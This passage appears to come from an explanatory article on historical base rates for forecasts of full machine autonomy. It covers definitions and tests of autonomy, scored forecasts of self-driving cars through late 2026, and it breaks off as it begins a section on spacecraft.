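# Historical base rates for predictions of full machine autonomy

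## What full autonomy means and how a forecast of it is checked

Full autonomy means that a machine does a whole job without a human operator. For almost a century, people have predicted the years by which cars would drive themselves, spacecraft and undersea vehicles would explore with nobody steering, and factories would run without workers. Many of those dates have passed, so we can count how often such forecasts came true and use that share, the base rate, as a starting point for judging the next one. To do this, we first have to decide whether each predicted event happened, which often depends on what "without a human operator" meant.

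Whether Rodney Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis has failed depends on whether a car that gets help from a person counts as driverless. Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. He gave 2032 as the earliest year for a driverless taxi service in a major US city that would let riders choose where to get in and out, even if it covered only part of the city. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concedes that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. But a Waymo car can request advice from a remote human when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, so Brooks does not count the service as driverless and holds that his forecast still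 stands. He has added a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted thing but depend on people working out of sight.

### Automatic, supervised and autonomous operation

A washing machine is automatic because it runs through a sequence that its designers fixed in advance. An undersea robot has supervised autonomy if it chooses its own path around a rock while a technician on the ship watches the video and can take over. In supervised autonomy, the machine does the work while a person watches, approves or stands ready to step in. In full autonomy, the machine does the work and nobody fills that role.

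Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that automation is a property of the machine alone, whereas autonomy is a relation, so one has to specify what the machine is independent from. A car may need nobody in the driver's seat and still depend on a remote control centre. SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the car industry uses, avoids the word "autonomous" partly for this reason. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls a system "cooperative" if it relies on outside parties for important functions. It also rejects "unmanned", because an empty vehicle may have a remote driver.

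A person can help a machine from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, the person answers the machine's question or suggests a path, and the machine still does all the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In teleoperation, the person controls the machine directly, braking and steering in real time. SAE International calls this remote driving and does not count it as automation. In practice, the two differ in how quickly the person must respond. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that remote assistance has no real-time requirement, so a slow answer delays the passenger by a few minutes, while a slow teleoperator may cause a crash.

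The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear in practice than in written definitions. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. However, some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, though this had happened only in training.

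### Two scales of automation and what they leave out

The best-known general scale comes from work on undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels run, in paraphrase, as follows:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
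2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
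8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should hear about it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Supervised autonomy is mostly at levels 5 and 6. The scale describes well who makes a decision and who hears about it, but it doesn't measure how often the person is needed. A submersible is rated 6 whether its operator vetoes one action a year or one every minute. The scale also doesn't record where the machine can work or how many machines one operator looks after.

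In MIT News' *Robots and us*, the historian of engineering David Mindell argues that aiming for 10, the top of the scale, does not necessarily bring more success. He says the Apollo computer allowed a less automated spacecraft, "closer to the perfect 5". Sheridan has also grown cautious, arguing in a comment in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

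For road vehicles, SAE International's six levels have become the standard vocabulary.

| Level | Name | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot go on | Limited conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person; the system handles either steering or speed | Person | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed; the person watches the road and supervises | Person | Yes |
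| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Person, on request or after an evident failure | Yes |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | No |

A Level 3 system can rely on a human to take over, but a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the operating limits that still apply at Level 4, which are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which a machine may work alone. SAE International calls these limits the operational design domain, and they can be very tight. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits don't necessarily reflect what the technology can do, because a manufacturer may set them with revenue or risk in mind.

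The SAE levels work badly for settling forecasts, and SAE International never meant them for that. A level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify it, and that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A prototype with a safety driver holding the wheel is still Level 4 if its makers intend the finished product to be Level 4, so a forecast of "Level 4 cars by 2020" could come true on the day a company built its first prototype and labelled it. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the levels are defined from an engineer's perspective and are less useful for describing what actual products can do.

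The levels do not settle the taxi question either. Brooks writes that relying on remote humans is "not what level 4 promises", but the current text allows it. A Level 4 vehicle that cannot find a way round some roadworks may be given a path by a remote person and remain Level 4. It would be Level 3 if it relied on a remote person to take over the driving when the system could not continue. However, the standard had no terms for remote support until its 2021 revision, three years after Brooks made his forecast, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A reader in 2018 could therefore reasonably take "driverless" to mean that no human would help.

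The level does not specify how many people support the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. A fleet with one agent per car could carry the same Level 4 label. The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars ask for help, and outsiders know little about that. Senator Markey's office (2026) put 14 questions to seven companies, some of them about how often humans intervene, and described its findings as "a stunning lack of transparency".

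Frequency matters because a system that rarely needs human help on a normal day may need it often when something goes wrong. Brooks recounts that when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A Level 4 system should stop when in doubt, as these cars did, but they could not get going again quickly without people. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* makes the relevant distinction for human drivers, separating trips on which a person may have to drive to maintain safety from trips on which a person may have to drive to reach the destination.

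### Four tests of full autonomy

Because "full autonomy" covers all these arrangements, anyone who forecasts it or scores a forecast needs to specify a test for it. Four tests cover most of what forecasters have meant. The airport people mover, a small driverless train or shuttle that runs between terminals, is simple enough to check against all four.

| Test | The machine passes if | Airport people mover |
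|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | it has done the task in a trial without human control | Passes |
| Restricted service | it is in regular use with nobody at the controls, within set limits and with people on call | Passes |
| Unassisted service | it does the same with no people on call to resolve cases during operation | Fails if control-room staff have to step in |
| Unrestricted autonomy | it works wherever and whenever a competent human operator would | Fails |

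SAE International notes that Level 4 vehicles of this kind have existed for many decades. They were possible early because they operate within easy limits, on a fixed course with barriers that keep everyone else out and shelter from the weather. Level 4 vehicles were already carrying the public by 1990, so anyone who predicted that year that they would one day do so was predicting something that had already happened.

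A people mover fails the test of unassisted service if a control-room operator has to restart a stalled car or free a jammed door while passengers wait. Overnight maintenance does not count against it, because the mechanics resolve nothing during operation. Physical help during a shift does, so a fleet that needs it is in restricted service however well it drives. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a Waymo customer left open.

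With unrestricted autonomy, the problem is how broadly to define the job. If the job is to move passengers between terminals, the people mover fails, because a human bus driver could take another road when the usual one closed. The people mover passes if the job is only to run along its track, since a human operator couldn't leave the track either. A forecaster can make even the hardest test easy by narrowing the job, so the job has to be defined before the test. The machine also doesn't have to handle conditions that would stop a competent human. For example, SAE International does not expect even a Level 5 car to drive through a white-out snowstorm.

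The tests count people rather than measure the machine's intelligence, because forecasters promised machines that would work without people and the savings depend on it. Dong and colleagues would hardly call a people mover autonomous, since it repeats a routine and they expect an autonomous machine to show something like intent and awareness. Some of the tests are easier for an outsider to apply than others. Anyone can take a ride and see that the driver's seat is empty, but checking for unassisted service requires staffing and intervention records, which companies seldom publish.

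### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the predicted thing happened. The cases chosen as similar enough form the reference class. In an invented example, a researcher collects 20 old forecasts that a machine would do its job without an operator by a given year, and all 20 dates have passed. By the forecast date, the machine had managed a demonstration in 12 cases, restricted service in 4, unassisted service in 1 and unrestricted autonomy in none. The base rate is therefore 60%, 20%, 5% or 0%, depending on which of these achievements counts as success.

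The choice of class moves the number as well. If the new forecast concerns delivery trucks, the researcher may prefer to look only at the 8 old forecasts about vehicles on public roads. Say that one of those reached restricted service on time: the base rate drops from 20% to 12.5%. The smaller class resembles the trucks more closely, but a single extra success would have doubled the figure. There is no formula for the right width, and two careful people may choose differently. (How late the misses were, and how wide the error bars should be, takes more than a simple count.)

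Brooks keeps a small real-world class of this kind, a chart of 20 predictions by major executives about self-driving cars. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and, by his scoring, none had come true. These misses are weaker evidence than 18 failures spread over several industries and decades would be, because the executives were talking about one technology in roughly the same few years, and a single shared mistake could account for most of the misses.

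People who know a project well tend not to reason this way. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely far too much on the first. Psychologists now call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman gives the example of a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. The team expected to need about two years but took eight. After the team made that estimate, Kahneman asked its one experienced member how comparable teams had fared. The member answered that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but had also guessed about two years despite already knowing this.

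Kahneman and Tversky did not recommend throwing the details away. They proposed to start from the class and move towards one's own estimate only as far as such estimates deserve:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between estimates of this sort and actual outcomes. If the class average is 8 years, the forecaster's own estimate is 2 years and *r* is 0.25, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.25 × (2 − 8) = 6.5 years. If *r* is 0, the details of the case have no predictive value and the corrected estimate is the class average. As *r* rises to 1, the corrected estimate moves towards the forecaster's own until the two are equal. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about a new machine is about how large *r* is.

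In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated with actual costs for 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than planned, and railways cost 45% more on average. They doubted that honest error could explain such a one-sided result, and suspected that promoters had lowered their estimates to win approval. A forecaster can use a base rate to correct for underestimates this large without having to work out whether optimism or salesmanship caused them.

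A change such as cheaper sensors or software that learns should raise *r*, but only to the extent that the earlier cases lacked it. People usually cite a change of this kind to argue that this time is different, and they may well be right that it has happened. The failed forecasts, however, generally rested on similar reasons.

### What a checkable forecast contains

A forecast that others can score needs a date, an event, a place and a test. Brooks's taxi forecast gives a date (2032), an event (a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off) and a place (a major US city), but no test. Whether Waymo counts against him depends on that test, because it would not if he had written "unassisted service", but he would have had to mark himself wrong under "restricted service". Place matters almost as much as the test. "Driverless in Phoenix" could mean the whole city or one fenced loop,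 so a good forecast states the operating limits that the machine must cover.

A dated forecast needs to say whether the event will happen by the date or no earlier than it. Brooks marks his predictions NET, for "no earlier than", or BY, for "by that year". A BY forecast fails if the date passes without the event, while a NET forecast fails only if the event comes before the date. A forecast of "within a few years" sets no date at which it would fail.

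People often repeat company targets as if they were forecasts. When Waymo promised to open in five more US cities during 2026, it was stating a plan that was largely within its control, whereas Brooks had no control over the result when he predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Companies also change their targets quietly. Brooks records that Tesla's chief executive announced in October 2025 that the company's Austin taxi service would grow to 500 vehicles that year, but by November was talking about doubling a fleet of 30. Targets belong in the historical record because people believed them and acted on them, but a scorer should label them and be ready to count them separately.

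A legal mandate, by contrast, tells somebody to bring the event about, and legislators can set one without believing that anyone will meet it. In its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, the US Congress set the goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The act used the phrase "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a fleet of teleoperated vehicles would have met the goal without passing any of the four tests.

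Probability forecasts have to be graded many at a time, because a single outcome cannot show that a probability was right or wrong. Someone who gives restricted service by 2030 a 70% chance is not proved wrong if it fails to arrive by then. One method of grading squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, and the forecaster with the lowest average over many forecasts has done best. Most historical forecasts of full autonomy gave only a year, without indicating whether the speaker thought the date a coin-flip or nearly certain, so a scorer can only count them as hits or misses.

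## Forecasts of self-driving vehicles and what happened

Most forecasts that gave a date for self-driving vehicles were too early, and many are still unresolved. Forecasts of only restricted service have started to come true, because several companies now run taxis with nobody at the controls. No company has yet shown that its road vehicles can work without people on call, or that they can drive wherever a competent human could.

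### Highways that would steer the cars

Futurama, Norman Bel Geddes's exhibit for General Motors (GM) at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, carried visitors over a huge model of America as it would look in 1960. People often cite it as the first forecast of the self-driving car, but Bel Geddes's own wording was more cautious. In *Magic Motorways* (1940), he promised that the cars and highways of 1960 would contain devices to "correct the faults of human beings as drivers". That describes equipment that stops a driver from making mistakes, which today would count as driver assistance. On a more generous reading, he meant cars that would drive themselves along special motorways. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which would make the forecast 65 years late on that reading.

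GM and the electronics company RCA spent part of the 1950s trying to build such roads. In 1957, RCA tested circuits buried under 400 feet of public highway outside Lincoln, Nebraska. The following year, GM ran a car along a one-mile road at its technical centre without anyone steering. Coils at the front of the car detected the field of a cable under the surface, and the steering kept the car centred over it. GM had passed the test of demonstration, but only for following a cable. Its film for the 1956 motor shows, *Key to the Future*, is a short musical set in 1976. In it, a family speaks by radio to a controller in a tower, then sits back while the highway controls the car. The setting did not commit GM to a date, so the film is of little use for estimating a base rate.

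Congress's 1991 highway act set the goal of having "the first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" in operation by 1997. In August 1997, a consortium that included GM ran about twenty automated cars, buses and trucks along 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego, with people sitting in the driver's seats. This met the goal on time, largely because a test track was enough. The Department of Transportation withdrew its funding soon afterwards, and no public automated highway followed.

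Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, thinks later forecasters went wrong by expecting driverless cars to replace human drivers one for one on unchanged streets. He believes self-driving cars could have come much sooner if we had adapted the infrastructure to them. He may be right about the engineering, but engineers had equipped short stretches of road by 1958 and again by 1997, and nobody paid to extend them. An equipped road is of little use until many cars can use it, and drivers have no reason to buy such a car until the roads exist.

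### Unmanned combat vehicles

The US defence act for fiscal year 2001 set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. The armed forces missed it by a wide margin, even though remotely controlled vehicles would have counted. In 2015, soldiers still crewed the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Thousands of small teleoperated robots had gone to Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to deal with bombs, but they were not combat vehicles under the act. The Army had expected many of its unmanned vehicles to come from Future Combat Systems, a programme the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

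Demonstrations progressed much faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prize money for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, the best entry got a little over seven miles along a 142-mile course. Nineteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, but the fleet still did not exist ten years after that.

### Google and the carmakers

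Several engineers from those races moved to Google, which started its self-driving project in 2009. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people would experience them. This implied a deadline of September 2017. Google gave a demonstration before then, in October 2015, when one of its cars drove a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through the streets of Austin. The project, by then called Waymo, began restricted service to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline, with driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area.

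According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms predicted through 2017 that self-driving cars would be available no later than 2022. Automotive World's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* recounts that Nissan promised full autonomy by 2020 and Ford promised thousands of fully autonomous vehicles by 2021. Ford's August 2016 announcement is unusually easy to score because it specified a high-volume Level 4 vehicle in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Ford put $1 billion into a partner, Argo AI, to build the driving system, according to Emerj, a market research firm. Argo closed in 2022, and Ford has never run such a service.

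A round-up of missed deadlines on the news site techyes includes two forecasts that went further than predicting a working driverless taxi. In 2015, Wang Jing, a senior vice president of the Chinese search company Baidu, said the company would be selling self-driving cars to Chinese customers by 2020. In 2016, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, said that "a majority" of rides on its network would be in fully driverless cars within five years. Baidu developed self-driving taxis instead, and Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, the year Zimmer's forecast was due.

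GM's forecast was closer than Ford's. In late 2017, GM told investors that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, would launch a driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019. In mid-2019, Dan Ammann of Cruise announced that the company needed many more test miles. According to Emerj, this pushed the launch "beyond the end of the year". By the spring of 2022, Cruise was carrying members of the public around San Francisco in driverless cars. If this restricted service counts as the launch, the forecast was a little over two years late.

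Honda's more modest forecast was more accurate. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* reports that Honda expected in 2017 to sell a Level 3 car by 2020 and released one in March 2021, about three months late. The forecast was not about full autonomy, but it suggests that carmakers can predict their own products when a human driver is there to handle the difficult cases.

The best-known collection of these promises is Brooks's 2017 chart of 20 predictions by executives. He shades a prediction pink if its date passes before it comes true, and adds an orange arrow if he has noticed the executive retracting it. By the end of 2025, none of the 18 overdue predictions had come true, even late, and some were past their date by as much as seven years. This result is only partly due to his strict definition of "driverless." Anyone who counts restricted service as success would call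 a promise like GM's late rather than unfulfilled, but Waymo's taxis do not fulfill a promise that another company, such as Ford, made about its own product.

### Musk's dated statements

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made at least 37 dated statements about automation at Tesla between September 2013 and January 2026. Their success rates vary greatly depending on what he promised.

| What Musk promised | Statements | Settled by early December 2026 | Came true on time |
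|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Production or licensing | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Full autonomy | 30 | 27 | 1 |

The two successes in driver assistance were Autopilot for highways, which Tesla released in October 2015, and the wide release of its supervised driving software in November 2022. Sorting the statements takes some judgement because Musk used "self-driving" for both kinds of product, but moving a few from one row to another would not change the overall result.

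The only forecast of full autonomy that came true was for a demonstration, which Musk predicted a few weeks ahead. He said in June 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the 28th. A Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles, by his account with nobody aboard and no remote assistance. One of the 26 forecasts that failed came close. Musk had promised an unsupervised paid service in Austin for June 2025, and Tesla opened a paid service that month, but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Other forecasts missed by much more. In April 2019, Musk was confident that there would be more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Brooks replied that there would be none, and Zona-M's *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021) quotes the message in which Brooks declared himself right.

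These 27 forecasts are far fewer than 27 independent trials. In October 2014, Musk predicted that within nine years a car's owner would be able to sleep until it arrived. From the end of 2015, he rarely gave a timeline longer than two years, so the predicted date moved about a year later each year. In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over his timelines, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Musk's forecasts are very useful for estimating a base rate for company announcements, but in a base rate for considered expert opinion they should probably count as one forecast or be left out.

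He forecast that by the end of December 2026 millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously, owners would be adding their own cars to the taxi fleet, and the service would cover a quarter to half of the United States. With less than four weeks left, Tesla has fewer than 2,000 taxis registered in Texas, its main market, and has postponed the owners' scheme to 2027.

### Forecasts with odds attached

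Executives rarely said how sure they were. Members of the public give probabilities for future events on the website Metaculus, where one user posted the question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) on the last day of 2015. Users settled on 35%, and the site resolved the question as "no" in January 2018. That forecast looks far better than the carmakers' confident dates, though it is a single result.

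In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. Some also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost, as only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. In retrospect, he thought that 30–40% would have been sensible in 2016 and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

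Driverless service reached the ten cities about three years late. Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had reached 14 cities by the start of September, when it accepted its first riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Christiano's second forecast was much better. In 2023 he guessed that it would take another two and a half years, until early 2026, before anyone could hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities, and he was wrong by only some months. Waymo was already running a service in one city when he made that guess, so he was forecasting an expansion rather than when the technology would work.

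Christiano also doubts that experts were wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he spoke to in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He saw the optimism in company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. This is his recollection of conversations, but people did bet against him. If he is right, any collection of public forecasts overrepresents optimists, because executives who doubt that the cars will be ready have no reason to announce a date.

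### Robotaxis and trucks in December 2026

Waymo has the largest service in the United States. Popa reports that it provides more than half a million trips a week, and Hong counted 15 US cities at the end of October, with 15 more on the company's list. Growth has been uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September and that nearly half the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and about 50 in Houston, where they cover 130 square kilometres of a city more than ten times that size. In new cities, Waymo often serves people from a waiting list first. Its *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone in San Antonio,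 San Diego and Tampa could hail a car.

A company's operating limits can also tighten. Waymo stopped its freeway trips in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the trips in late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway operation an imminent hazard and banned it from 11 November, as Popa recounts. Waymo then restricted freeway trips across the country, which its spokesperson called temporary in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Service on city streets is unaffected, so Waymo still meets the test of restricted service. A forecast that specified freeways would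 have counted as correct in November 2025 but not a year later.

Tesla caught up quickly during 2026. It began removing the monitors from some Austin cars in January, and by August the whole fleet there seemed to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla now carries passengers with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. All eight qualify as restricted service, although the service areas in Tampa and Orlando are only about 25 square miles each. In the San Francisco area, every Tesla taxi still has a safety driver, so the service there is supervised autonomy. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not specify whether the 10 million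 includes supervised miles. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

Zoox, owned by Amazon, is much smaller. At the end of 2025 it was offering free rides in vehicles with no steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its best week of October 2025. Both companies keep remote staff to help cars that get stuck, so they too have reached only restricted service.

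A service can pass a test and later disappear, as Cruise's did. Cruise was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. GM suspended the service that year and closed the business in December 2024. A scorer would have recorded a late success in the summer of 2023 but might have recorded a failure two years later. It is better to record when a service first passed and to note separately whether it lasted.

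Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, a company led by the former head of Google's car project, said in 2021 that it would haul freight without drivers by the end of 2023. Its first trucks with an empty cab ran between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, about 16 months late, and within weeks the truck manufacturer asked for a person back in the driver's seat. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, by December 2026 Samsara, which makes record-keeping software for fleets, was offering to log autonomous driving by trucks from Aurora and its rivals Kodiak AI and PlusAI, so that this time no longer counts towards any driver's working hours. This suggests regular use but doesn't show how many trucks run with nobody in the cab.

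### The dispute over people on call

None of these services is driverless by Brooks's definition. He argues that when he made his predictions, a self-driving car meant one that drove wherever it was told to go with no further human control, and that people now use the term for something less. Brooks thinks that remote staff give a car instructions every few miles, and points out that Cruise admitted to human intervention a few percent of the time. He also describes a Waymo that came down his street while a driver was unloading a pallet from a delivery truck. It tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it stopped or backed away. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. The car did so only after a long pause, and he infers that somebody had told it where to go.

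Waymo replies that its staff advise and the car drives. Its own figures support the claim that the advice takes up little time. With about 70 agents on duty at any moment and more than 400,000 rides a week at the beginning of 2026, the agents could have spent at most 1.8 minutes on the average ride, even if they were never idle:

70 agents × 168 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

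But help that takes little time may still be frequent. If an agent needs ten seconds to answer a question, the same staff could answer ten questions on every ride, so Brooks's "every few miles" is compatible with Waymo's numbers. Establishing how often the cars get help would require a count of requests, which Waymo has not published.

Even with such a count, they would still disagree about what a taxi driver does. Steering and braking take up nearly all of a driver's working time, and Waymo's cars do both themselves. But the car on Brooks's street apparently needed help to realise that a truck was not going to move, which takes a human driver a second or two. However "driverless" is defined, the taxis meet the criterion for restricted service but not the one for unassisted service.

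Brooks also argues that the cost of remote staff offsets some of the savings from removing the driver, so the rate of intervention will determine whether these companies make money. But remote agents can be only a small part of Waymo's costs. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people on 40-hour weeks, who would cost $30 million a year at $100,000 each. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. The difference is large even though some of that loss belongs to other businesses in the division and the $30 million excludes the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars.

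### What the sceptics got wrong

Brooks's forecast that a taxi service with free choice of stops would arrive no earlier than 2032 looks far too late, and he came close to conceding this in January 2025. He has not marked himself wrong, partly because Waymo has people on call and partly because its cars choose the exact pickup spot and rarely drop him right at his house. The second reason is fair given the event he described, but most riders would probably say that the service had arrived.

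Brooks made a clearer mistake about Tesla. In January 2026, he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". The taxi, called the Cybercab, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. In 2019 and 2020, Brooks had correctly expected Musk's dates to pass with nothing delivered, and he seems to have kept extrapolating from that record after the situation had changed.

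Academics made the same kind of error earlier. In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2004) used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task so complicated that it was hard to imagine writing rules for it. Google's cars were driving in city traffic within about six years. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their prediction can't be scored, and the same is true of much scepticism. People who say only that something is a long way off are seldom proved wrong in public, unlike those who name a year such as 2020.

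Other sceptical forecasts have held up well. The people who bet against Christiano won. In 2018, Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. The first prediction was right by about a year. Waymo would still be well short of 50 cities if it opened in all 15 it lists next.

### The forecasts in one table

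The table leaves out Brooks's chart as a whole and most of Musk's statements, because repeated promises about the same product would dominate the table. When a forecast gave only a year, the delay is counted from the end of that year. "Open" means that the event had not happened by early December 2026, so the delay shown is a minimum. All delays are rounded to whole years.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Event | Test | Outcome | Years late |
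|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bel Geddes, for GM | 1939–40 | 1960 | Cars that drive themselves on motorways (generous reading) | Restricted service | Waymo freeway rides, November 2025; paused a year later | 65 |
| US Congress | 1991 | 1997 | Automated roadway or test track | Demonstration | San Diego, August 1997 | On time |
| US Congress | 2000 | 2015 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | None; remote control was enough | Missed | Open, 11 |
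| Brin, Google | 2012 | 2017 | Ordinary people can ride | Restricted service | Phoenix area, October 2020 | 3 |
| Wang, Baidu | 2015 | 2020 | Self-driving cars on sale in China | Restricted service | Baidu runs taxis instead | Open, 6 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | 2018 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | Restricted service | Some Austin taxis, January 2026 | 7 |
| Same forecast | 2015 | 2018 | Same event | Unrestricted autonomy | Missed | Open, 8 |
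| Metaculus users, 35% | 2016 | Start of 2018 | Fully autonomous cars | Restricted service (assumed) | Resolved "no"; Phoenix area, October 2020 | 3 |
| Christiano, 60% | 2016 | July 2023 | Ride services in 10 US cities | Restricted service | Between February and September 2026 | 3 |
| Ford | 2016 | 2021 | High-volume Level 4 taxi fleet | Restricted service | Partner closed in 2022 | Open, 5 |
| Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | 2021 | Most Lyft rides driverless | Restricted service | Missed | Open, 5 |
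| GM | 2017 | 2019 | Driverless taxis in dense cities | Restricted service | San Francisco, 2022; closed by 2024 | 2 |
| Brooks | 2018 | No earlier than 2032 | Taxi service with free choice of stops | Not specified | San Francisco, 2024, if restricted service counts | 8 early, or still standing |
| Musk, Tesla | 2019 | 2020 | A million robotaxis | Restricted service | Missed | Open, 6 |
| Aurora | 2021 | 2023 | Freight trucks without drivers | Restricted service | Texas, spring 2025; person soon back in the cab | 1 |
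| Musk, Tesla | June 2025 | 28 June 2025 | A car drives itself from factory to customer | Demonstration | Austin, June 2025 | On time |

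## Forecasts of autonomous spacecraft and what happened

Spacecraft have done some jobs without human help for half a century. A Mars lander, for example, touches down or crashes before anyone on Earth can react. But people still plan most of what spacecraft do, and NASA's boldest forecasts for the year 2000 either failed or described things nobody measured.

### Why space should favour autonomy

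Nobody can drive a Mars rover by remote control. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) puts the average distance to Mars at 225 million km, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way:

225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second = 750 seconds

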